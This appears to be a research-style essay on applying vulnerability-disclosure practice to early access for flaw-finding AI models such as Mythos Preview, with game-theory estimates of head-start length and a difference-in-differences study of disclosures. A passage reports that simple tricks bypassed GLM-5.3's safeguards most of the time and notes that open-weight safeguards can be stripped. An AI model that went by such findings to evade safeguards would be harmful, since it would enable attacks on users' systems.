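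A vulnerability report describes one flaw in one product, often in a few sentences. A model can be used to find such flaws, and nobody can predict how many it will find. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it publicly described the model's capabilities and withheld only access to it. A developer that controls access can close a partner's account, whereas someone who reports a flaw can't take back what the vendor's staff have learned. However, the partner still knows whatever it found before the account closed.

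Each of those findings is an ordinary software flaw, so the ordinary disclosure rules can apply. The partner reports it, the vendor patches it, and they publish. An early access programme therefore includes many embargoes on individual flaws as well as a restriction on access to the model itself, and a good argument for the embargoes does not automatically support restricting access.

Each flaw also has a vendor who can, at least in principle, patch it. A model's skill at finding flaws can't be patched in this way, because it is not a defect and removing it would make early access useless to partners. The closest equivalent is the set of classifiers that block dangerous requests to Claude Fable 5, but they don't affect other companies' models. Everyone else's software therefore has to be fixed, and some of it no longer has anyone to maintain it. An article summarised in Schneier on Security's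 *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) points to the growing risk from unsupported legacy systems.

Hardware is also slow to replace. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, note that chips with flaws like Meltdown can stay in service for decades. They suggest giving defenders early warning of such flaws where possible, since preparing a workaround is much easier than retrofitting one after attacks have begun. Early access is valuable here because it gives defenders time to prepare, but the flawed chips remain in use after the head start ends.

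### When many people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is reasonable if probably no one else has found it, but AI has made that less likely. In April 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers at an online store pay nothing. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the vendor replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. An unknown number of others may have found the flaw without reporting it.

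Open-source maintainers were seeing the same thing. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, said separate groups using AI had reported the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as greg k-h (2026), said duplicate reports about the Linux kernel were arriving within the few days it took to get a fix accepted.

The number of reports also makes embargoes harder to keep. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on a security mailing list, that his colleagues were trying to manage so many flaws in private that they were breaking embargoes by accident. Some developers were asking public AI services for help with flaws that were supposed to be secret. He reasoned that a much larger group of volunteers could help if the projects made reports public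 on arrival.

In the same thread, Tarreau (2026), a Linux developer, was already treating AI-found flaws as known, releasing fixes quickly and leaving unnecessary detail out of the public description. Bachmeyer (2026) argued that a project should refuse embargoes for flaws found with a public AI model, because the finder cannot know who else has found them with the same tool and said nothing. An embargo may therefore hide nothing from attackers, and it delays the repair because working in secret takes longer.

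Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed to Tarreau in early May that security bugs found by AI should be public. Linux 7.1 came with new guidance by Tarreau, the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, under which anyone who identifies a bug with AI assistance "must treat it as public". The reason, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, is that several researchers tend to find the same bug at once, often on the same day.

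Some of Stanley's colleagues objected that AI services are slow and expensive. The claim that anyone could find a flaw with the same model may then mean little more than that anyone can find any flaw, given enough time and money. A contributor posting for the company ROI AI argued that public reports help attackers and pressure maintainers. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (Kaufman, 2026) favoured keeping embargoes but making them very short, since AI can speed up repairs too. Walton (2026) passed on Anthropic's suggestion that maintainers use models to weed out duplicates and draft patches, but warned that a project doing so would need very thorough tests.

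The maintainers were mostly worried about models that anyone can use. A flaw that only Mythos Preview could find would be a better candidate for an embargo, because fewer people could discover it independently. Restricting a model therefore helps keep its findings secret, though it is hard to tell how much. Tarreau thinks a determined attacker could find the same flaw by running a small model several times, and that bigger models only find it faster.

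The developer also has to estimate how soon attackers will have an equally capable model, and it has less reason to expect a long delay than the finder of a software flaw does. A flaw may stay undiscovered for decades, as the one in OpenBSD did, because nobody looks in the right place. But many companies are working towards the next level of AI ability at the same time. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that freely downloadable models are about eight months behind the best ones.

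### Patches that attackers can read

A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. This used to take skilled people days. Anand used an AI model to do this for a patch to React, a toolkit that many websites use, and had a working exploit 30 minutes after downloading the changes.

Repairs still reach users slowly. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, distinguished two delays that people often conflate. A company may take time to build its supplier's finished repair into its own product, and users then take time to install the update. A phone can therefore stay vulnerable for weeks while the repaired code is publicly visible.

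Two Linux flaws in the spring of 2026 showed how little time defenders may have. A team called Xint Code found the first, Copy Fail, with a one-hour AI scan. The flaw gave attackers full control of most Linux systems, and Iranian attackers were using it within days of publication. Hyunwoo Kim then reported a related flaw, Dirty Frag, and agreed on a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux, but the embargo lasted only hours. According to The Decoder, other people had independently discovered the same class of flaw and published it. According to Kaufman, Kim's fix was already visible in the public code, and someone worked out what it was for. Kaufman adds that a second researcher had independently reported the flaw nine hours after Kim. When the details spread, no distributor had an update ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

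According to Kaufman, the fix itself revealed the vulnerability. Early-access partners who patch their products before a model's general release likewise publish clues that attackers can study with the models they already have. Kaufman tested whether three public models would identify a Linux fix as a security patch, and all three did. When he removed the accompanying description, one classified it as definitely a security patch, one as probably a security patch and one as unlikely to be one. He ran each test only once and warned against reading much into the comparison.

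Access to a whole model also creates far more repair work than a single vulnerability report does. Ee and Kraprayoon expect AI to find flaws faster than people can fix them, because developers have to test each patch for conflicts with other software. A faulty update can cause widespread disruption, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports around the world in 2024. A ninety-day deadline that gives developers plenty of time to fix one flaw may therefore be far too short when they have a thousand to fix.

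### A wide circle and no fixed date

Intel could list the kinds of company that had to know about Meltdown, but almost anyone who maintains software could use a model that finds flaws. Glasswing's membership roughly quadrupled within two months. Each new member raises the chance of a leak, and leaks have occurred even in Microsoft's long-running programme for giving security firms advance notice of flaws.

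Intel's reason for telling few companies about Meltdown does not apply to early access to AI models. Telling a water company in 2017 would not have produced a repair any sooner. Giving a model to a company that writes software for water systems might well do so, because the company can search code that nobody else is examining. Wider access brings more repairs but also more risk, and a developer has to weigh the two. The choice is easier in ordinary disclosure because most outsiders could do nothing useful with the information.

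The two practices also differ in what happens if nobody acts. If a vendor ignores a report, Project Zero still publishes after 90 days, whereas a restricted model stays restricted until its developer releases it. Glasswing began without a release date, so a partner could put off its repairs without missing a deadline. A fixed date would put partners under the kind of pressure that Arora and colleagues describe, since attackers would get the model on that day. It would also commit the developer to releasing a model that might still be dangerous. Tying release to adequate safeguards, as Anthropic did, is easier to defend as a safety measure, but it gives partners much less reason to hurry.

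OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) drops the fixed date even for ordinary flaws, leaving the timetable open by default when the company finds them in other people's software. OpenAI expected AI to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which would take longer to fix. It kept the right to publish when that was in the public interest. Anand and the Linux developers concluded from the same trend that everyone should move faster. OpenAI's policy gives overworked volunteers more time, but it takes the pressure off slow vendors just as other people become more likely to find the same flaws.

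### Proposals built on the analogy

AI companies were borrowing from vulnerability disclosure well before 2026. In an early statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic said that developers should have a way to tell one another about risks in their models and how to reduce them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed that anyone who discovered a dangerous ability in a model would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies able to respond, so that they had as long as possible to prepare before the public heard.

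This plan is closer to vulnerability disclosure than early access is, because people share the specific fact that a certain model can do a certain thing. It also takes the decision about whom to warn away from the developer. But a warning helps only those who can act on it. A water company that learns a model can break into its control systems still does not know where the vulnerabilities are. The 2024 plan accounted for this in its example of a cyber capability found before release, which the government and AI developers use together to protect critical infrastructure. The plan also aimed to strengthen reporting requirements from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

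The differential access proposal of 2025 dealt with sharing the model itself rather than warnings. It suggested that developers agree on common rules for early access, such as giving major software makers 90 days to look for flaws in their own systems with a new model, and it named coordinated disclosure as a possible pattern. Project Zero also gives vendors 90 days, but to repair one known flaw. A partner with a new model has to learn to use the model, search its own code, sort the results, write patches and get them to users, without knowing at the start how many flaws there will be. Ninety days may still be a useful convention, but experience with single flaws is not evidence that it is long enough.

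After Glasswing began, four employees of Comcast, the American cable and internet company, proposed "Responsible Advanced Access" in a paper for Aspen Digital. They drew more on the history of vulnerability disclosure than on its timetable. They argued that researchers and vendors came to trust the process once its rules were public and predictable, and that access to AI models needs the same kind of rules. They listed five questions a public framework should answer. The table compares their answers with what developers were doing in December 2026.

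| Question | Answer in the proposal | Practice in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, or whose technology makes them likely to find important flaws | Anthropic and OpenAI publish entry requirements, and Google publishes its priorities |
| What must participants do? | Keep the model secure, test in a structured way, share lessons promptly and coordinate with peers | Contracts cover security and permitted uses in detail |
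| How does access widen? | In phases, so that repairs begin before the ability spreads | In phases, on a schedule that each developer sets |
| Who convenes and coordinates? | Existing public-private bodies, such as industry councils and groups led by the US standards institute NIST | Each developer, with the US government helping to review applications for Anthropic's highest tier |
| Who defines the rules? | The framework itself, with stated limits, enforcement duties and penalties | Each developer |

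Developers have made the most progress on the first question. They have changed little on the last two, which underlie the paper's complaint that private companies should not decide such things alone. The paper was written by people with a stake in the answers. Comcast was not among the named launch partners of Glasswing, and as a large communications company it would have a strong claim under the eligibility rule the paper proposes. The questions would still be worth asking, even if all six premises failed, because they concern how openly the decisions are made.

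*Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, from the software trade association BSA, calls for a similar but voluntary arrangement. It proposes a single phased process that has clear criteria and is consistent between countries, with the strongest tools going first to the most capable and influential defenders. Comcast's proposal would base priority largely on how much harm an organisation's failure would cause. Both rules would admit the maker of a major operating system, but they could rank a large power company with a small security team very differently.

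Neither proposal gives a way to decide when a restriction should end. Even a well-run process would not by itself get repairs to the organisations that need them. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the 2025 proposal, now focus mainly on getting repairs to them. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that a hospital or water company can run, and send engineers to install them.

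### Biology

Ee and Kraprayoon expect head starts to become relevant in other fields, including biology, as models improve. Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help someone with modest training make a virus more dangerous, and gives vaccine researchers and health agencies the model 90 days before everyone else.

People defending against biological threats have no equivalent of a software update to send out, and the model would point to many possible viruses instead of one that needed a vaccine. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, and it took billions in government spending on a single known virus. Countermeasures usually take years, and some diseases still have no vaccine after decades of work.

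A countermeasure also has to reach the people who need it. Ee and Kraprayoon recall that China largely kept Covid-19 out for about two years after its first lockdowns. But its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones, and too few vulnerable old people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon use this example to warn software companies against wasting a head start. It applies even more directly to biology, where a delay many times longer than 90 days was not enough.

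Some biological defences can be patched like software. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. If a model could design a sequence that evaded those checks, a researcher could tell the companies privately so that they could improve their screening. Private disclosure would suit this case because the flaw is specific, the people who could fix it are identifiable, and few others need to know about it. The fix would protect only against attackers who buy their DNA from companies that screen, so it would make general release only somewhat safer.

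O'Brien and colleagues also considered a biological case in which someone improves a freely available design tool so that it gives real help with making pathogens. The tool is already public, so its release can't be held back. Their reporting system would let governments follow progress in the field and develop countermeasures gradually. That is a sensible use of early warning, but unlike vulnerability disclosure, it has no embargo, deadline or fix that removes the danger.

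A developer that restricts a dangerous biological model has to justify a lasting access tier, like the one for GPT-Rosalind, because it cannot point to repairs that partners will finish in a few months.

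## How long the head start should last

Project Zero gives vendors a 90-day deadline, but Glasswing's partners had no set date. Two papers from the summer of 2026 use game theory to work out how long partners should have a model before everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) weighs the damage from attacks against the drawbacks of delay, and estimates that the best head start for Mythos Preview is three to six months. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) also considers how much of the harm a partner should pay for if attackers break in. Neither paper includes competing developers, and by the end of August 2026 a Chinese company had published a comparable model for anyone to download.

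### The developer's choice

An attacker only has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both sides get a better AI model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still has less to do.

Landolt and colleagues turn this into a game with three players. The developer moves first and commits to a window, *W*, which is the number of week-long rounds for which the defender has the new AI model and the attacker has only the previous one. A window of zero is an immediate general release. The developer can also keep the new model from both sides for all 48 rounds. The defender and the attacker then compete. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others respond.

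In every round, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The chance of success depends on which AI model that side has, and a side that fails can try again. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds. About 11% of users then install it each round, so it takes nine rounds to protect everyone. An attacker with a working exploit can use it in every remaining round, though the damage shrinks as more users install the patch. The attacker can also skip the search and work out an exploit from the shipped patch.

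The researchers solve the game for every possible window, working backwards from the last round, and pick the window that gives the developer the highest payoff:

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *c* × *W*

The defender's welfare, *u*, is the negative of the damage from attacks, minus a small penalty for each action the defender takes. Withholding the model for one round causes a loss, *c*. A longer window reduces the damage but adds to the loss from delay, so the developer should end the window when another round would add more loss than it would prevent in damage. Arora and colleagues' planner faced a similar trade-off when setting a deadline for a patch.

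### Who finishes first

The table gives the estimated chance of success per round for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. A step that succeeds with probability 0.31 in each round takes about 3.2 rounds on average (1/0.31).

| Step | Opus 4.6: chance per round | Average rounds | Mythos Preview: chance per round | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
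| Build an exploit | 0.14 | 7.1 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Work out an exploit from a patch | 0.17 | 5.9 | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 4.2 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 3.4 | 0.37 | 2.7 |

Suppose the developer releases Mythos Preview to everyone at once. Adding up the steps, with one more round for the defender to ship, gives:

Attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds

Defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds

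The attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. With Opus 4.6 on both sides, the attacker's lead would have been only a week and a half. The lead is longer with Mythos Preview because the model improved more at building exploits than at any other step.

Early access reverses the order, so the defender ships a week and a half before the attacker finishes. While the attacker has only Opus 4.6, it needs about 11.7 rounds (1/0.22 + 1/0.14).

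Shipping the patch first does not prevent all the damage, because most users have not yet installed it when the attacker is ready. On these averages, an immediate release exposes users to the equivalent of 7.6 weeks of full-strength attack, and early access cuts that to about 3.1 weeks. In the full game, which also allows for luck, the average saving for one flaw is only about 2.2 weeks. For example, an attacker who has found the flaw but has only Opus 4.6 still has a 36% chance of building the exploit within three weeks.

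### Twelve weeks or twenty-four

The best window for Mythos Preview is 12 rounds when there is one flaw and 24 rounds, or about 168 days, when there are two. With two flaws, the defender needs about 20 rounds on average to ship both patches because it can take only one step per round. Compared with immediate release, the 24-round window lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

Landolt and colleagues also compared five AI models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, assuming the attacker and defender always had the same one. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 as the shared model improved, while the defender's welfare barely changed. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Withholding the new model from everyone doesn't help either, since it leaves the defender no better equipped than the attacker and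 delays access by 48 weeks.

To test how much the result depended on their estimates, the researchers randomly varied the success rates 150 times for each of four successive model launches. With one flaw, some head start was best in 80 to 95% of the draws, with the highest share for Mythos Preview. The typical head start fell from 25 rounds for OpenAI's o4-mini to 12 for Mythos Preview, probably because better models let defenders finish sooner.

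The speed of writing and testing patches affected the outcome more than anything else the researchers varied. A developer might therefore achieve as much by helping its partners test patches faster as by giving them several more weeks.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The success rates in the table are estimates from a panel of five imaginary experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all played by one language model, GPT-5.1. The panel read benchmark results and judged how often each step would succeed in a week. The five characters are likely to share the model's mistakes, and the random draws reflect only how much the characters disagreed. The 80 to 95% is therefore not the probability that early access is the right policy.

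The loss from delay is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05 a week, on a scale where a week of attack at full strength counts as a loss of 1. They chose this value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. At that rate, the 24-week window loses 1.2 to delay and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48. If the weekly loss were three times as large, the same window would lose 3.6 and be slightly worse than immediate release, and the developer should choose a shorter one. Some head start remained best at every rate the researchers examined for this launch, so the case for having one is stronger than the case for any particular length. They say that the game identifies a strategy and not a precise duration.

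A developer deciding how long the head start should last may count its own lost sales but not the work that millions of users could have done with the model. It may also ignore some of the damage that attackers do to other people. The head start that suits the developer could therefore be too long or too short for everyone else.

The game includes at most three flaws because the calculation grows quickly with each one, whereas Glasswing's partners found thousands. Doubling the window each time the number of flaws doubles would give absurdly long windows, since real companies have many engineers working at once. However, their capacity to test and ship patches is still limited.

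Some assumptions favour the defender. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real security team can, and the attacker never gets the new model early, though in practice a leak would end the head start at once. Other assumptions exaggerate the danger, since the attacker bears no costs and cares only about doing damage.

Attackers may also move much faster than they do in the game's weekly rounds, where an attacker with Mythos Preview needs more than three weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave a freely downloadable model up to 48 hours to attack the Firefox browser using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It succeeded against all six versions they tried, at about $1,000 each once the set-up was in place. Similar attempts on Google Chrome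 failed, and the most recent Firefox attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw.

A faster attacker of this kind would change the worked race only slightly. If it needed only a week after the patch shipped, it would be ready at about 11.2 rounds instead of 11.7. The nine weeks that users take to install the patch matter more, and a better AI model does not shorten them in this game. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A head start is more useful to companies that can update their users that quickly than to a maker of hospital equipment, whose customers may take months to install a patch.

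### Making partners use the time

The defender in Landolt's game always does its best, but a real company bears only part of the harm from a breach and may have other uses for its engineers. Gans studies a bank and an attacker that both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. Policy sets how long the bank has to search before the attacker can begin, and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

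Gans shows that making the bank pay for only part of other people's losses can be better than making it pay for all of them, even when the bank has a head start. Full liability would make the bank care about those losses as much as its own, so it would repair more flaws. But the attacker expects this and hurries to find a flaw before it is repaired, which cancels out some of the benefit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach would do $100 million of harm. A bank liable for half of that spends $4 million on defence and faces a 10% chance of a breach. Full liability would lead it to spend $7 million. If the attacker carried on as before, the chance would fall to 5%, and the extra $3 million would prevent $5 million of expected harm. But if the attacker hurried and the chance fell only to 8%, the extra spending would prevent $2 million of expected harm, so half liability would be the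 better policy.

The attacker has not begun work during the head start and so cannot speed up. Extra spending in that period goes entirely into removing flaws. The best level of liability therefore stays the same or rises as the head start gets longer, and full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But everyone else has to wait for the model, and if waiting is harmful, a shorter head start with partial liability can be better overall.

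The best combination of head start and liability may involve withholding the model, staging access or releasing it immediately. Withholding makes sense when wide availability is worth little compared with the harm it would allow. Staging makes sense when the bank can remove enough flaws in the time available to justify the wait. As availability becomes more valuable, the best head start gets shorter and liability may get weaker, until immediate release is best. If AI makes both sides better at searching for flaws, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, but the head start need not get longer. That fits the shrinking windows in Landolt and colleagues' results.

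Gans's policy conclusions apply when the bank's initial exposure is small. A well-run bank might meet that condition, but a hospital with years of unrepaired flaws probably would not. Money and engineers may help organisations like that more than liability would.

Another model, in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), also has an attacker who may at first search harder as the defender improves. The attacker gives up once

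*m* × *μ* > *v* × *r* / *k*

The left side contains the rates at which the defender finds flaws (*m*) and repairs them (*μ*). The right side contains the value of a successful attack (*v*), the productivity of the attacker's search (*r*) and the cost of searching (*k*). If the repair rate stays fixed and the defender finds flaws faster, the attacker's effort rises until the defender reaches a quarter of the rate needed to deter the attacker, and then falls. The chance of a successful attack never increases as the defender speeds up, so the attacker's reaction reduces the benefit of defence but does not make it counterproductive.

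The formula also shows why fast repairs matter so much when attacker and defender have the same AI. If a new model doubles how fast each finds flaws, but repairs take as long as before, both sides of the inequality double and the attacker is no closer to giving up. If it also doubles the speed of repairs, the left side quadruples and deterrence becomes easier.

### When rivals catch up

All these calculations assume that the developer or a policymaker decides when attackers get the new ability, but another company can end the head start by releasing a model that is just as good.

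Competing closed models came quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was still weaker at writing exploits, scoring 40.7 on the ExploitBench test of that skill, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. By late June, OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

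The release of a competing closed model does not necessarily help attackers, because its developer can restrict what it does. The public version of GPT-5.5, for example, restricted high-risk cyber requests. Open-weight models put a firmer limit on how long the head start can last, because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

The UK institute, known as AISI, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the range on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a June model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours,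 it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, also put GLM-5.2 level with a model four months older.

AISI warned that these figures could not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's large jump. A test later in July suggested that this might take a while. Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, got further than GLM-5.2, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But in 41 attempts to write exploits, it never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target. The leading closed models achieved this in about 20 of 41 attempts.

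On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Two weeks is a short head start, since a defender with Mythos Preview in Landolt and colleagues' game takes more than three weeks on average just to find one flaw.

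In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in late September that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had "now arrived". In their tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that unrestricted models are dangerous. But Nathan Lambert, a writer on AI who is sceptical of such warnings, also judged that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level.

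More recent estimates of the gap are close to AISI's July figure. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The gap in general ability was only about four months in May, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so closed models appear to have a longer lead in security than in most other work. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and on three new simulated networks the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 had in June, a lag of about five months.

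### How much time partners really had

About 20 weeks passed between the announcement of Glasswing on 7 April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Launch partners had a little longer because, as Mosk notes, they were already using the model in March. The 24-week window from the two-flaw game would have run until 22 September, more than three weeks after attackers could first download GLM-5.3. The organisations that joined in June had at most 12 weeks, including the time they needed to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

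The time users take to install patches shortens the useful head start further. Four months is about 17 weeks, so if users take nine weeks to install a patch, partners have about eight weeks to find the flaw, write the patch, test it and ship it. The game's defender needs more than ten weeks on average, even with Mythos Preview. A seven-month lag would leave 21 weeks, which is enough for the average flaw but not for a long backlog. Time a developer spends choosing partners after its model is ready also reduces the time partners have.

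These calculations assume that an open-weight model does serious harm when it arrives, which Lambert doubted. In early October, he argued that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He also thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. By the end of October, after a run of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. For example, someone with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the website that carries it.

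Events in September are weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 could be downloaded, partners had spent months fixing important software, and Mosk's data suggest that they removed many flaws before attackers found them. If little happened in September, that could be because the danger was always modest or because the head start worked.

Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, restricting the closed model does little to stop attackers and mostly inconveniences defenders who would prefer a hosted product with support and monitoring. A developer could therefore plan to end a head start when independent tests show that an open-weight model has caught up, or sooner if partners finish their repairs or the closed model's safeguards become good enough. AISI already runs suitable tests. Partners would not know the exact end date, but a published estimate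 of four to seven months would give them a reason to hurry.

This rule would apply to one model at a time. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic had given its vetted users Mythos 5.2. Partners who get each new version early can stay several months ahead of attackers indefinitely, but each time they have new flaws to fix before the next open-weight model arrives.

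## What early access to Claude Mythos Preview achieved

Project Glasswing's launch partners had about 20 weeks before anyone could download a comparable model. In that time they published far more flaws than before, including serious ones, and Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, estimates that access more than doubled the number they published. There is no sign so far that attackers exploited the extra flaws. Nobody has measured how many customers installed the fixes, so it is harder to say how much safer they are. Open-source maintainers have been receiving reports much faster than they can deal with them.

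### Comparing firms with and without access

A newly published flaw normally gets an identifier in the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, usually when a fix is released. Mosk collected every flaw in the catalogue from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 that appear only in China's national database, for a total of 177,104. He assigned each flaw to the company whose product it affects.

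The thirteen companies counted as having access are the twelve named launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei and Lenovo. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of these firms could join Glasswing.

Mosk uses difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in the group without access from the change in the group with it. This avoids crediting Mythos Preview with the effect of anything that raised disclosures everywhere, such as better public AI models. Suppose a partner goes from 20 published flaws a month to 60 after the launch, while firms without access go from 10 to 15. If the partner's disclosures would also have grown by half without the model, they would have reached 30, so access doubled them to 60.

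In simplified form, the equation is:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

*N* is the number of flaws a firm published in a month, and adding 1 keeps months with no flaws in the calculation. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences, such as Microsoft always publishing more than CrowdStrike. The month effect accounts for changes that affected every firm that month. *β* is then the extra growth of firms with access. Over the six months before and after the launch, *β* was 0.784. Since *e* to the power 0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120%.

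This works only if the two groups, whatever their starting levels, would have grown by the same proportion without Glasswing, which nobody can observe directly.

### More flaws, including serious ones

The average partner published 29 flaws a month before the launch, and Mosk estimates that this rose by about 36. High-impact flaws, those rated above the median for the damage they allow, rose by about 150%, or 23 a month. The number of flaws that an attacker can use over a network without a password roughly doubled.

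The model found hard flaws as well as easy ones. The number of memory errors found roughly doubled. AI is especially good at finding these because they make a program crash, which confirms the error. The number of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, also roughly doubled. Finding these requires understanding what the software is supposed to do.

The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that most of the flaws were new rather than a backlog of old reports. The number of flaws credited to a firm's own security team also rose from about 4 a month to 32.

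Flaws credited to people outside the affected firm also rose, from about 18 a month to 54, and account for more of the total increase than in-house finds. A few of these people may have worked for another partner, but most were newcomers with no credited flaws in 2024. Public AI tools are a likely reason for their arrival. Some of the growth that Mosk measures therefore probably did not come from Mythos Preview.

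The increase also varied widely between organizations. Microsoft's disclosures rose from about 100 flaws a month before the launch to nearly 600 between June and September, and Google's rose from 70 to about 670. The Linux Foundation's hardly changed. JPMorganChase published none before or after, perhaps because a bank mostly writes software for its own use. Mosk's main estimate gives each firm's growth equal weight, so Microsoft and Google do not dominate it. When he instead estimates the number of flaws directly, which gives large firms more influence, he finds that disclosures roughly tripled.

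### How much of the rise was due to Mythos

Anthropic chose large American companies with strong security teams as its partners, including some that build AI models themselves. These companies might have been about to publish more flaws even without early access. Mosk repeated the comparison in several ways to check for this.

| Version of the comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
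| 267 Chinese firms (main estimate) | About 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | About 90% |
| Allowing partners their own long-term growth trend | About 100% |
| Separating out the change since February, when Claude Opus 4.6 appeared | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 only | About 40% |
| A pretend launch one year earlier | None |

The last row is reassuring because the method found no effect where nothing had happened. The two groups also did not clearly diverge in the months before partners got the model. The rise is still about 100% or more whichever single partner is left out.

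The result for Opus 4.6 matters more for judging early access. Chinese firms lacked Anthropic's public models as well as the restricted one, so the main estimate partly reflects the effect of Opus 4.6, which most of the world could buy. When Mosk separates the two models, the effect of Mythos Preview is still substantial, but about half the main estimate.

The comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel and several banks, comes closer to measuring what the restricted model added for a company that could already use the best public ones. Its estimate of 40% is statistically weaker and probably understates the effect. The comparison stops after two months, before the largest increases, because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing in June. At least one had access earlier. Mosk counts Cloudflare among the 26 firms without access, but Anthropic cited it in May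 as a partner that had already found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview.

China's disclosure rules are another possible source of error. Since 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and the law restricts what anyone may share abroad. The rules would distort the comparison only if their effect changed. If they tightened in spring 2026, the partners' growth would look larger than it was. Mosk looked for signs of tightening and found none. Published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193, and the share published through bodies that vendors don't control stayed at just over 60%. He can't rule out that the authorities held back flaws that never reached a public database.

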